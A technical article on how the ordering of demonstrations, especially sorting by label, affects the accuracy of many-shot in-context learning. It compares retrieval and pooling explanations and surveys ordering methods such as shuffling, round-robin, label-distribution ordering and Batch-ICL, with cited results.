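| Updates happen one at a time | Does not apply to a simple vote | Later groups overwrite earlier ones | Rises towards the end |
| Representations depend on nearby labels | Query matches are less reliable | The rule rests on poorer information | Roughly flat |
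| The model expects labels to repeat | Last label gets an extra vote | Last label has a higher prior | Flat except for the last label |

The position profile can therefore help identify why a model is sensitive to order, but not whether it retrieves or pools examples. Mistral's accuracy on TacRED labels that appear late in the prompt fits either distance-weighted retrieval or pooling that loses earlier examples. The flat profiles of GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro fit either retrieval or pooling, when combined with poor representations or an expectation that labels repeat.

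### What happens when the prompt contains more similar demonstrations?

Most of the evidence for retrieval comes from experiments that don't involve sorting. On Banking-77, Bertsch and colleagues compared randomly chosen demonstrations with ones selected for each query using BM25, a search method based on word overlap. Selecting with BM25 raised accuracy by 51.5 points with one demonstration but only 4.9 points with 1,500.

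We would expect this if the model can find similar demonstrations by itself. A single random demonstration has the query's label only about 1 time in 77. But 1,500 random demonstrations are 15% of the training set, so they have about a 96% chance of including at least one of the 20 examples most similar to the query. Searching for similar examples beforehand then adds little.

The shrinking gain is weaker evidence than it seems, because a pooling model would produce it too. Such a model learns a better rule from more random demonstrations, so choosing them carefully helps less. A gain of 51.5 points also becomes impossible once accuracy with random demonstrations exceeds 48.5%. The researchers also filled the rest of each BM25 prompt with random demonstrations once they ran out of examples that shared words with the query, so the two kinds of prompt became more alike as they got longer.

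A comparison between short and long prompts is more persuasive. With demonstrations retrieved by BM25, the original 4,096-token Llama-2 reached 93.2% on Banking-77, while the 80,000-token version reached at most 88.1% with random demonstrations. The short prompts also did better on TREC, TREC-fine and NLU, though not on Clinic-150. A few similar demonstrations can therefore produce higher accuracy than a much larger random set. This doesn't show how a model uses the larger set when no retriever selects demonstrations for it.

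In the abstract of the 2024 workshop version, Bertsch and colleagues attributed most of the gain from long prompts to "attending back to similar examples rather than task learning". They dropped that contrast from the abstract of the 2025 revision and concluded instead that in-context learning with many demonstrations "may not require long-context for encoding the demonstration set at all".

The newer wording is closer to what the block-attention experiments tested. They showed that the model doesn't need to combine distant demonstrations before the query. It could still combine them at the query, where many layers of attention have access to the whole prompt.

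Bertsch and colleagues still present retrieval as their hypothesis in the 2025 version, however, and in its conclusion they still attribute the benefit of long prompts mainly to retrieval during prediction. They contrast retrieval with attention among the demonstrations, so their claim does not rule out task learning.

### What happens when the most similar demonstrations are missing?

Removing similar demonstrations is a better test, because a model that relies on them should lose accuracy even when hundreds of others remain. Zou, Khalifa and Wang did this in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* to separate tasks that depend on similar demonstrations from tasks that might need all of them.

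For each query, they made one version of the prompt without the 10% of demonstrations most similar to it, and another without the 10% least similar. They measured similarity with BM25 and repeated the test at seven prompt lengths from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Their sample learning ratio is

average over lengths of (score without the least similar 10% / score without the most similar 10%).

A ratio well above 1 means the similar demonstrations matter more. A ratio near 1 means removing either kind has about the same effect.

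Across six models, the ratio was high for all the classification tasks in this test, though lower for DialogRE, which asks for the relation between people or things in a dialogue. It was also high for one reasoning task that resembles classification, which asks what shape a piece of drawing code describes. The ratio was close to 1 for mathematics, summarisation and most other reasoning tasks.

Removing similar demonstrations might hurt performance only because it removes the correct label. To check this, Zou and colleagues replaced the most similar demonstrations with the least similar ones that had the same labels. Classification tasks still had higher ratios than other tasks, both with BM25 and with a search method that compares meaning. Wording therefore matters in addition to the label, as expected if the model retrieves similar examples.

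They also gave Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-72B only the most similar 10% of demonstrations from Banking-77 and Clinic-150. Accuracy was nearly the same as with the full prompt, especially at 64,000 tokens. Removing only that 10% lowered accuracy substantially at every length.

This is the strongest evidence for retrieval on the kind of task where sorting causes a loss. It is hard to explain with a simple rule to which every demonstration contributes equally, because removing a tenth of them should then have little effect.

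More flexible forms of pooling are harder to rule out. For example, a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that allows for very many possible rules, makes an average prediction that is a weighted sum of the known outputs. The largest weights usually go to examples similar to the query, so removing those examples would hurt its predictions too. Unlike in a simple vote, each example's weight also depends on the other examples, so two near-duplicates share their influence instead of counting twice.

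A ratio near 1 doesn't show that a model pools evidence, because the ratio would also be 1 if the model ignored the demonstrations. Zou and colleagues classified 5 tasks as similar-sample learning and 11 as all-sample learning, and the average scores in the two groups changed very differently as prompts got longer.

| Model | Similar-sample tasks, 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 128,000 | All-sample tasks, 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 128,000 |
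|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 31.6 | 63.6 | 72.9 | 40.5 | 40.7 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38.8 | 73.1 | 65.6 | 53.3 | 56.4 | 18.6 |
| Mistral-Large | 49.2 | 77.1 | 61.9 | 61.5 | 60.9 | 16.7 |

On the similar-sample tasks, all four models gained at least 27 points between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens. On the all-sample tasks, none gained more than about 3 points over the same range, and two models' scores had collapsed by 128,000 tokens. The researchers also compared new demonstrations with repeated copies of old ones, and found that the new ones helped little on some all-sample tasks. The term "all-sample learning" therefore describes what these tasks are meant to require, but there is little evidence that the models learn from all the samples.

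A more direct test would give wrong labels to the demonstrations least similar to the query, instead of removing demonstrations. This should hardly affect a model that relies on retrieval. A model that infers one rule from the whole prompt should become less accurate, because most of its evidence would be wrong.

### Evidence for learning beyond retrieval

Studies of attention heads suggest that copying labels from similar demonstrations is not the whole explanation. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared two kinds of heads in 12 language models. Induction heads find an earlier match and copy what followed it, while function-vector heads compute a compact representation of the task. By disabling heads of each kind, they found that few-shot performance depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models.

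Many of the function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training, so the two mechanisms are probably related. It is also unclear how far the result extends to long prompts. A compact representation might be enough to indicate that the task is to name a user's intent, but distinguishing 151 intents could still require looking up individual demonstrations.

*Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) raises another objection, which is that a model that could only copy labels from the prompt would always fail when the correct label was missing. The retrieval formula has the same limitation because it gives a missing label zero probability. This matters much less with 1,169 Clinic-150 demonstrations, which almost always include the query's label, than with short prompts, where the model has to use knowledge from training to make up for missing labels.

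Order affects reasoning tasks differently. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) studied demonstrations with chain-of-thought explanations, which write out the steps to an answer. Across five random orders of the same demonstrations, accuracy varied little on classification tasks, but on reasoning tasks it varied more as the number of demonstrations grew.

This fits a model that looks up examples for classification but builds up a method step by step for reasoning. The study interprets the growing variation as a sign of learning that depends on the order in which the model reads the examples. But variation alone can't prove this, because results might also vary more if the model struggled with long prompts. Still, the result means that evidence for retrieval on Clinic-150 shouldn't be extended to mathematics without further tests.

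### Similar demonstrations are not the same as nearby ones

The loss from sorting does not by itself support the retrieval account, which concerns how similar demonstrations are to the query. Sorting moves most useful demonstrations farther from the query, but every demonstration that resembles the query is still in the prompt. A model with equally good access to all positions could find these as easily as before.

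Experiments that move similar demonstrations within the prompt give little evidence that models rely more on those near the test input. Bertsch and colleagues usually ordered BM25-retrieved demonstrations by relevance, but shuffling them did not significantly change accuracy on any dataset.

Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, compared random order with two orders based on similarity to the query, one with the most similar demonstrations at the start of the prompt and one with them at the end. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

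| Task | Random order | Most similar first | Most similar last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.539 | 0.534 | 0.539 |
| Reasoning | 0.650 | 0.641 | 0.648 |
| Summarisation | 0.310 | 0.307 | 0.309 |
| Translation | 0.553 | 0.557 | 0.552 |

All these differences are within the reported variation between runs. If influence fell steeply with distance, putting the most similar demonstrations last should have helped noticeably on classification, at least for a model that uses retrieval.

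Ordering by similarity also tends to group demonstrations that have the query's label, since similar requests often have the same label. This partial grouping caused no visible loss either, but it is much milder than full sorting because it groups the other labels less strictly. It also places the correct label's demonstrations near similar requests with different labels, which might provide useful contrast.

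The same study gives a reason to doubt the retrieval explanation, because choosing similar demonstrations rarely helped. Baek and colleagues tested several ways of choosing 64 demonstrations, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets. Choosing the demonstrations most similar to the query was significantly better than random choice in only 5 of 54 comparisons, including 3 of the 15 classification comparisons. Choosing a diverse set was better in 6 of those 15.

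The researchers suggest that random sets are already broad enough. They represented each demonstration as a point based on its meaning and measured the volume the points enclosed. A random set of 64 usually enclosed more than 80% of the full dataset's volume. If similar examples are already there, a retrieval model gains little from a search.

That explanation is weaker for tasks with many labels. With 77 equally common labels, 64 random demonstrations would leave out the correct one about 43% of the time. Broad coverage of the space can't help a model copy a label that isn't in the prompt. Similarity search should therefore help on such a task, as it did for Bertsch and colleagues. The larger models may have relied more on knowledge from training, and a test with ten runs per setting could miss a small gain. The result still suggests that retrieval from the prompt is only part of how these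 models classify.

### Local encoding followed by lookup

One version of retrieval explains the sorting loss without any preference for nearby demonstrations. It has two stages:

1. As the model processes each demonstration, it builds a representation that depends on the input, the label and a few demonstrations just before it.
2. At the query, it compares the new input with all these representations and copies labels from the best matches, wherever they are in the prompt.

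Sorting would damage only the first stage. The right demonstrations would remain available, but their representations would be harder to tell apart.

The block-attention results fit these two stages, and so does the lookup process that Gao and Gao found in small models.

However, there is no direct evidence that sorting damages the first stage, and the second stage could pool information instead of retrieving it. Two-stage retrieval also doesn't explain why Mistral and InternLM2 did well only on the last TacRED labels. Explaining that result would also require a recency bias or an expectation of repeated labels.

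Repeating the removal test of Zou and colleagues on sorted prompts would show whether the model can still retrieve similar demonstrations. In a shuffled prompt, removing the demonstrations most similar to the query lowers accuracy substantially. If sorting makes them hard to match, the model should already be using them less, so removing them should lower accuracy less. If accuracy falls as much as it does in a shuffled prompt, the model can still retrieve them, and the loss from sorting must come from something else, such as a preference for the last label.

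## When does grouping help, and how should demonstrations be ordered?

Grouping can help when the examples in a group share one part of a pattern and differ in another, or when each worked solution leads to the next. A label-sorted classification prompt meets neither condition. None of the language-model experiments described here shows a clear benefit from grouping by label, so a random shuffle is a sensible default for classification.

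### Blocked and interleaved examples

Research on human learning compares blocked order, which presents related examples together, with interleaved order, which mixes them. People tend to learn better from blocked examples when a simple rule governs the task and from interleaved examples when no such rule exists. *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) reproduced both patterns in neural networks.

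One of their tasks was to sort items into two categories. Each item had two features, similar to the length and angle of a line. One feature decided the category in the rule-like version of the task, and both did in the other version. The network received 16 items from each category. Blocked order was label-sorted, since it presented all the items from one category before any from the other.

A network that learned by changing its weights did better with interleaved items in both versions. When the items were in blocks, training on the second category erased what the network had learned about the first, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Such forgetting has no direct counterpart in a prompt, where the weights stay fixed.

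Russin and colleagues also trained a network on many similar tasks so that it could learn a new one from 32 examples in its input. This network did better with blocked examples on rule-like tasks. But they attribute that advantage to its training tasks, which had also used simple rules and blocked order.

A network can therefore learn to benefit from label-sorted input, at least with two labels. But in Wu and colleagues' content moderation study, which also used two labels, grouping demonstrations by label lowered Mistral's accuracy when there were 32 or more demonstrations. Training on sorted input might explain the difference, though the models and tasks also differ in most other ways.

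In an experiment with language models, Russin and colleagues grouped the examples by feature instead of by label. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had to predict where coloured animals belonged on a five-by-five grid, where colour determined one coordinate and animal determined the other. The prompt gave the nine locations in one full row and one full column, and the models had to work out the other 16. Both models were more accurate when the prompt listed the row and column one after the other, in either order, than when it mixed them.

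Each of the nine demonstrations has a different location, so no two share a label. In a block of blue animals, one coordinate stays the same while the other changes with the animal, which shows which coordinate each feature determines. In a Clinic-150 label group, every answer is the same, so nothing in the group shows how that intent differs from others. The grid result supports grouping only in very short prompts where answers have separate parts.

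### Grouping by subtask

Some prompts mix demonstrations of several tasks. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can combine two skills that the prompt demonstrates separately. For example, an asterisk before two words means "replace each with its opposite", and a hash sign after them means "swap them". A query with both symbols requires both operations. The prompt contained demonstrations of each skill and some examples of the two combined.

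The researchers compared a full shuffle with three grouped orders, which put the combined demonstrations first, in the middle or last. They describe the accuracies of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B as "drastically different" across the four orders, but they plot the values and don't state them in the text. They treated order as a nuisance and shuffled the demonstrations in their other experiments.

This comparison shows that the order of whole groups can matter, but it covers only one task. Every query needed both skills, so grouping the demonstrations with the combined ones last also put the most relevant ones next to the query. Any benefit could therefore come from their position and not from grouping. Separating these effects would require comparing the shuffle with an average over all the group orders.

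Labelling demonstrations is another way to show which ones belong together. When Liu and colleagues tagged each demonstration as the first skill, the second skill or the combination, average accuracy across their tasks rose from 53.4% to 64.8% for Llama-7B and from 78.2% to 82.3% for Mistral-7B. Adding more demonstrations of the separate skills still tended to lower accuracy, because the models often performed only one of the two operations.

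### Smooth orders for worked solutions

Order may matter more when demonstrations include worked reasoning. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* also reports a second test of the growing variation in accuracy between random orders, again using five orders but with a new sample of demonstrations. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy in percentage points.

| Model and task | 16 demonstrations | 32 | 64 | Longest prompt |
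|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 (128) |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 (128) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 (90) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 (90) |

Variation across orders was higher in the longest prompt than in the shortest for three of the four models, but it grew steadily with prompt length only for Qwen2.5-14B. A standard deviation estimated from five orders is typically off by about 35%, so most of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

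The content of the demonstrations mattered too. When Llama-3.1-8B received explanations it had written, the standard deviation stayed below 1.7 points at every length. Its accuracy with 32 demonstrations also rose from 22.2% to 35.9%, even though the researchers deliberately chose explanations that ended in wrong answers.

The study proposes ordering worked solutions so that the topic and method change smoothly. An embedding model turns each demonstration into a vector **e**ᵢ, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The turn at demonstration *i* is the angle between two consecutive steps:

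*θ*ᵢ = angle between (**e**ᵢ − **e**ᵢ₋₁) and (**e**ᵢ₊₁ − **e**ᵢ).

The angle is 0° if the sequence continues in the same direction and 180° if it doubles back. The ordering method, Curvilinear Demonstration Selection, looks for a path with short steps and small turns. An exact search would be impractical, so the method uses an approximate travelling salesman solver. The solver takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor for up to 128 demonstrations.

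The smooth order did better in 18 of 24 comparisons across three tasks, two models and four prompt lengths, and its average gain over all 24 was 1.6 points. The largest gain was 5.42 points, for GPT-5.2 on geometry with 64 demonstrations (from 75.37% to 80.79%). With 128 demonstrations, the gain was only 0.21 points.

The headline figure probably overstates the usual benefit because it is the best of many results. The researchers also compared the smooth order with one original order rather than an average over random orders, so an original order that happened to perform poorly would inflate the gain. With a different embedding model, the gain at 64 demonstrations was 1.46 points.

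A control experiment gives better evidence that smoothness itself matters. The researchers built a second order that also kept similar demonstrations close together but made the turns as sharp as possible. The smooth order scored higher in all 16 comparisons, by 2.7 points on average. Part of that difference may be because sharp turns hurt performance, since the sharp order sometimes scored much lower than the original order.

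Smoothness explains the growing variation less easily. A longer random order contains more sharp turns, but the average sharpness of its turns should vary less from one random order to another, just as shuffled label positions become more alike in longer prompts.

Worked solutions may need a different order from labelled examples because the model uses their steps. In another test, the researchers kept every geometry question and answer but replaced all the explanations with a copy of the first one. This made little difference with 16 demonstrations, but with 128 it lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 73.07% to 70.56%.

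Applying the smooth method to classification would be risky. Requests with the same label often have similar meanings, so a path with short steps would tend to place them next to each other and partly recreate a label-sorted prompt. The study tested the method only on reasoning tasks.

### Shuffling and cycling through the labels

A random shuffle takes almost no effort and keeps any label from dominating a long stretch of the prompt. But a single shuffle can still produce a bad order by chance, particularly in a short prompt.

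Round-robin order cycles through the labels, using one demonstration of each per round. In a balanced Clinic-150 prompt with 151 labels and eight demonstrations of each, this puts the nearest demonstration with the query's label 76 places before the query on average, and never more than 151. In a random shuffle, the average is 134 places, and the distance exceeds 151 about a third of the time. In label-sorted order, the average is 601.

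Round-robin order also gives each demonstration neighbours with many different labels. If sorting by label lowers accuracy because of recency bias or a lack of contrasting neighbours, round-robin should do at least as well as shuffling. None of the many-shot studies discussed here compares the two directly. Any benefit over shuffling may be small, since random reordering has little effect on accuracy in long prompts.

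A fixed rotation could also skew predictions, because a model that picked up the pattern would be biased toward whichever label came next when classifying the query. Shuffling the label order in each round avoids this, because any label could come next after a complete round.

If label counts are unequal, rare labels can run out first, leaving only common ones in the last rounds. A model with a recency bias would then favour those labels. Spreading each label's demonstrations evenly over the prompt would prevent this.

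### Averaging several shuffles

Another option is to run the same query with several shuffles and average the model's label probabilities. If the orders are independent, averaging four of them halves the random variation from order. Averaging does not remove a bias that all shuffles share, such as a preference for a common word.

Averaging over more shuffles takes more compute. Four orders of the 1,169 Clinic-150 demonstrations take up about 104,000 tokens. The model can process each order once and store the results for later queries, but every query must still attend to four prompts. Averaging is therefore most attractive for short prompts, where it takes little compute and order matters more.

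Averaging predictions across shuffles is different from averaging accuracy scores. Many studies run several shuffles and report the mean accuracy, which describes a typical single shuffle. A user can't infer from that mean how accurate the combined predictions would be.

### Choosing an order from label distributions

Xu, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Example Ordering Guided by Label Distributions*, choose among random orders without labelled test data. Their method, Probability Distribution Ordering, works as follows:

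1. Draw 24 random orders of the same demonstrations.
2. Give the model an empty query after each order and record the probability of each label.
3. Score each order by how far these probabilities are from equal.
4. Keep the orders with the lowest scores.

The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. With *L* labels and probabilities *p*(*y*), it is

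Σ *p*(*y*) × ln[*L* × *p*(*y*)].

With two labels, an order scores 0.082 if it results in label probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 for an empty query. An order that results in 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.005, so the method selects it over the first.

If unlabelled examples are available, the method averages the model's predictions over them and compares the result with the expected label frequencies, which can be assumed equal or known from elsewhere. The calibration of Zhao and colleagues instead corrects the scores after the order has been fixed, and the two methods can be combined.

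The researchers tested eight demonstrations on 13 datasets with 2 to 14 labels. They kept the best 4 of 24 orders for each of five demonstration sets. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. "Corrected" scores are calibrated using an empty query, similar to the method of Zhao and colleagues.

| Model and scoring | Random order | Chosen with an empty query | Chosen with unlabelled examples | Label frequencies also known | Best orders, chosen with labels |
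|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 65.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 69.6 | 70.8 |
| OPT-13B, corrected | 67.0 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 71.1 | 73.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 70.8 | 71.2 | 73.1 | 74.0 | 75.5 |
| LLaMA-13B, corrected | 72.2 | 72.0 | 73.9 | 75.5 | 77.4 |

The empty query alone gave a gain of at most one point. Knowing the label frequencies gave 3.2 to 4.1 points, over half of the gain possible with labelled examples. But the researchers took those frequencies from the true labels of the 256 examples used to choose the order. A rough estimate might give a smaller gain.

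Choosing the demonstrations helped more than choosing their order. When Xu and colleagues used the same scores to pick the best 20 of 120 random demonstration sets, accuracy with known frequencies rose by 4.0 to 7.1 points over random choice. Both tests kept one candidate in six, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

The empty-query version needs 24 passes through the model, while using 256 unlabelled examples needs 6,144. On the long Clinic-150 prompt, those 6,144 passes would process about 160 million tokens, or far fewer if the model caches each order and reuses it. The gain is also likely to be smaller there, because long random orders produce similar predictions. For a long prompt, the empty-query score may be more useful as a warning that an order strongly favours some labels.

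### Making predictions independent of order

Another approach changes how the model processes demonstrations so that their order cannot matter. *Batch-ICL* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) pairs the query with each demonstration separately, runs the model on each pair up to a chosen layer, and averages the internal states at the query's last token. The average then replaces the corresponding state in a run on the query alone, which produces the answer. A label-sorted list therefore gives the same prediction as a shuffled one.

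With four demonstrations, Batch-ICL was more accurate than ordinary prompting on all five classification tasks tested. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two Llama-2 models, averaged over ten demonstration sets.

| Task | 7B, ordinary | 7B, Batch-ICL | 13B, ordinary | 13B, Batch-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 54.9 | 58.7 | 63.8 | 69.7 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 53.0 | 65.2 | 78.1 | 79.2 |
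| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 50.7 | 52.4 | 51.1 | 56.7 |
| AG News (topic) | 28.7 | 29.3 | 30.5 | 31.4 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 40.5 | 66.9 | 52.4 | 56.5 |

Many of these scores are close to chance, which is 50% for the two-label tasks and 25% for AG News. The largest gain is also hard to interpret. Roughly two thirds of MRPC pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "paraphrase" would about match the 66.9% in the table.

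On SST-2, Batch-ICL was more accurate than ordinary in-context learning for 60% to 90% of all possible orders of two to five demonstrations, depending on the model and the number of demonstrations. With five demonstrations, it beat 64% of orders for the 7B model and 61% for the 13B model. Batch-ICL's predictions are consistent because they don't depend on order, but ordinary in-context learning with a good order can still be more accurate.

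One reason may be that the demonstrations no longer contextualise one another. A variant of Batch-ICL restores some interaction by averaging again at later layers. After four rounds, this raised the 7B model's accuracy on SST-2 from 58.8% to 62.1%, but it made almost no difference on RTE. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer for each test item.

Batch-ICL is also unproven for the prompts where sorting does the most harm. The largest test used 70 AG News demonstrations. Increasing the number from four to 70 raised the 13B model's accuracy from 31.4% to 39.1%, but the 7B model peaked at 39.4% with 20 and fell to 33.3% with 70. With four demonstrations, Batch-ICL processed the AG News test set in 513 seconds, compared with 697 for ordinary prompting. But with 1,169 demonstrations, every new query would need 1,169 short runs. The method also needs labelled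 validation data to choose the layer, and the researchers used 300 examples.

Research on linear regression suggests that a model can generalize better when its output does not depend on the order of its inputs. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning*, compared transformers with DeepSet, a network with this property. DeepSet did better when the test data differed from the training data in various ways. Linear regression is far simpler than classifying text, so this doesn't show that a language model would gain as much.

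### How a prompt can become sorted by accident

A program that balances the classes may loop over the labels and add eight demonstrations of each to the prompt. This produces a label-sorted prompt unless the program shuffles the list afterwards.

Taking rows from a data file in their stored order can leave out many labels. If a copy of Clinic-150 lists one intent after another, with 100 requests for each, the first 1,169 rows cover only about 12 labels. Shuffling those rows would mix their order but not add the missing labels, so the whole file has to be shuffled before rows are selected.

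One line of code can check whether a file is sorted by label, by counting how often a row has the same label as the row before it. About 1.3% of neighbouring rows should match in a shuffled copy of Banking-77, compared with over 99% in a sorted copy. The same check works on the finished prompt, and is worth running for every dataset because different copies may store the rows in different orders.

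### What an experiment should report

A study of many-shot prompts should state its ordering rule, including the order of the label groups if it sorts by label. It should also give the number of demonstrations per label, because 1,000 demonstrations is about 500 per label on a two-label task but fewer than seven per label on Clinic-150.

Researchers should use separate random seeds for choosing the demonstrations and for ordering them. If one shuffle does both, as in the main experiments of Bertsch and colleagues, the variation between runs combines the effects of selection and order. A standard deviation estimated from ten orders has a typical error of about 24%, compared with 35% from five. For sorted prompts, the ordering seed should also change the order of the groups, so that the same labels do not always come last.

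A position profile needs more data than an average accuracy. With 250 test requests, Clinic-150 has fewer than two per label. Dividing the prompt into fifths leaves about 50 requests in each, for a margin of error of about ±14 points at Llama-2's accuracy on sorted prompts. Repeating the test with different group orders narrows the margin.

The share of errors that repeat the last label is easy to calculate from saved predictions. At 58.7% accuracy, a model makes about 103 errors on 250 requests. If these were spread evenly over the wrong labels, the last label would account for fewer than one of them on average. Even ten errors that repeat the last label would be strong evidence that the model is biased towards it, and repeating the test with a different label last would show whether position is the cause.
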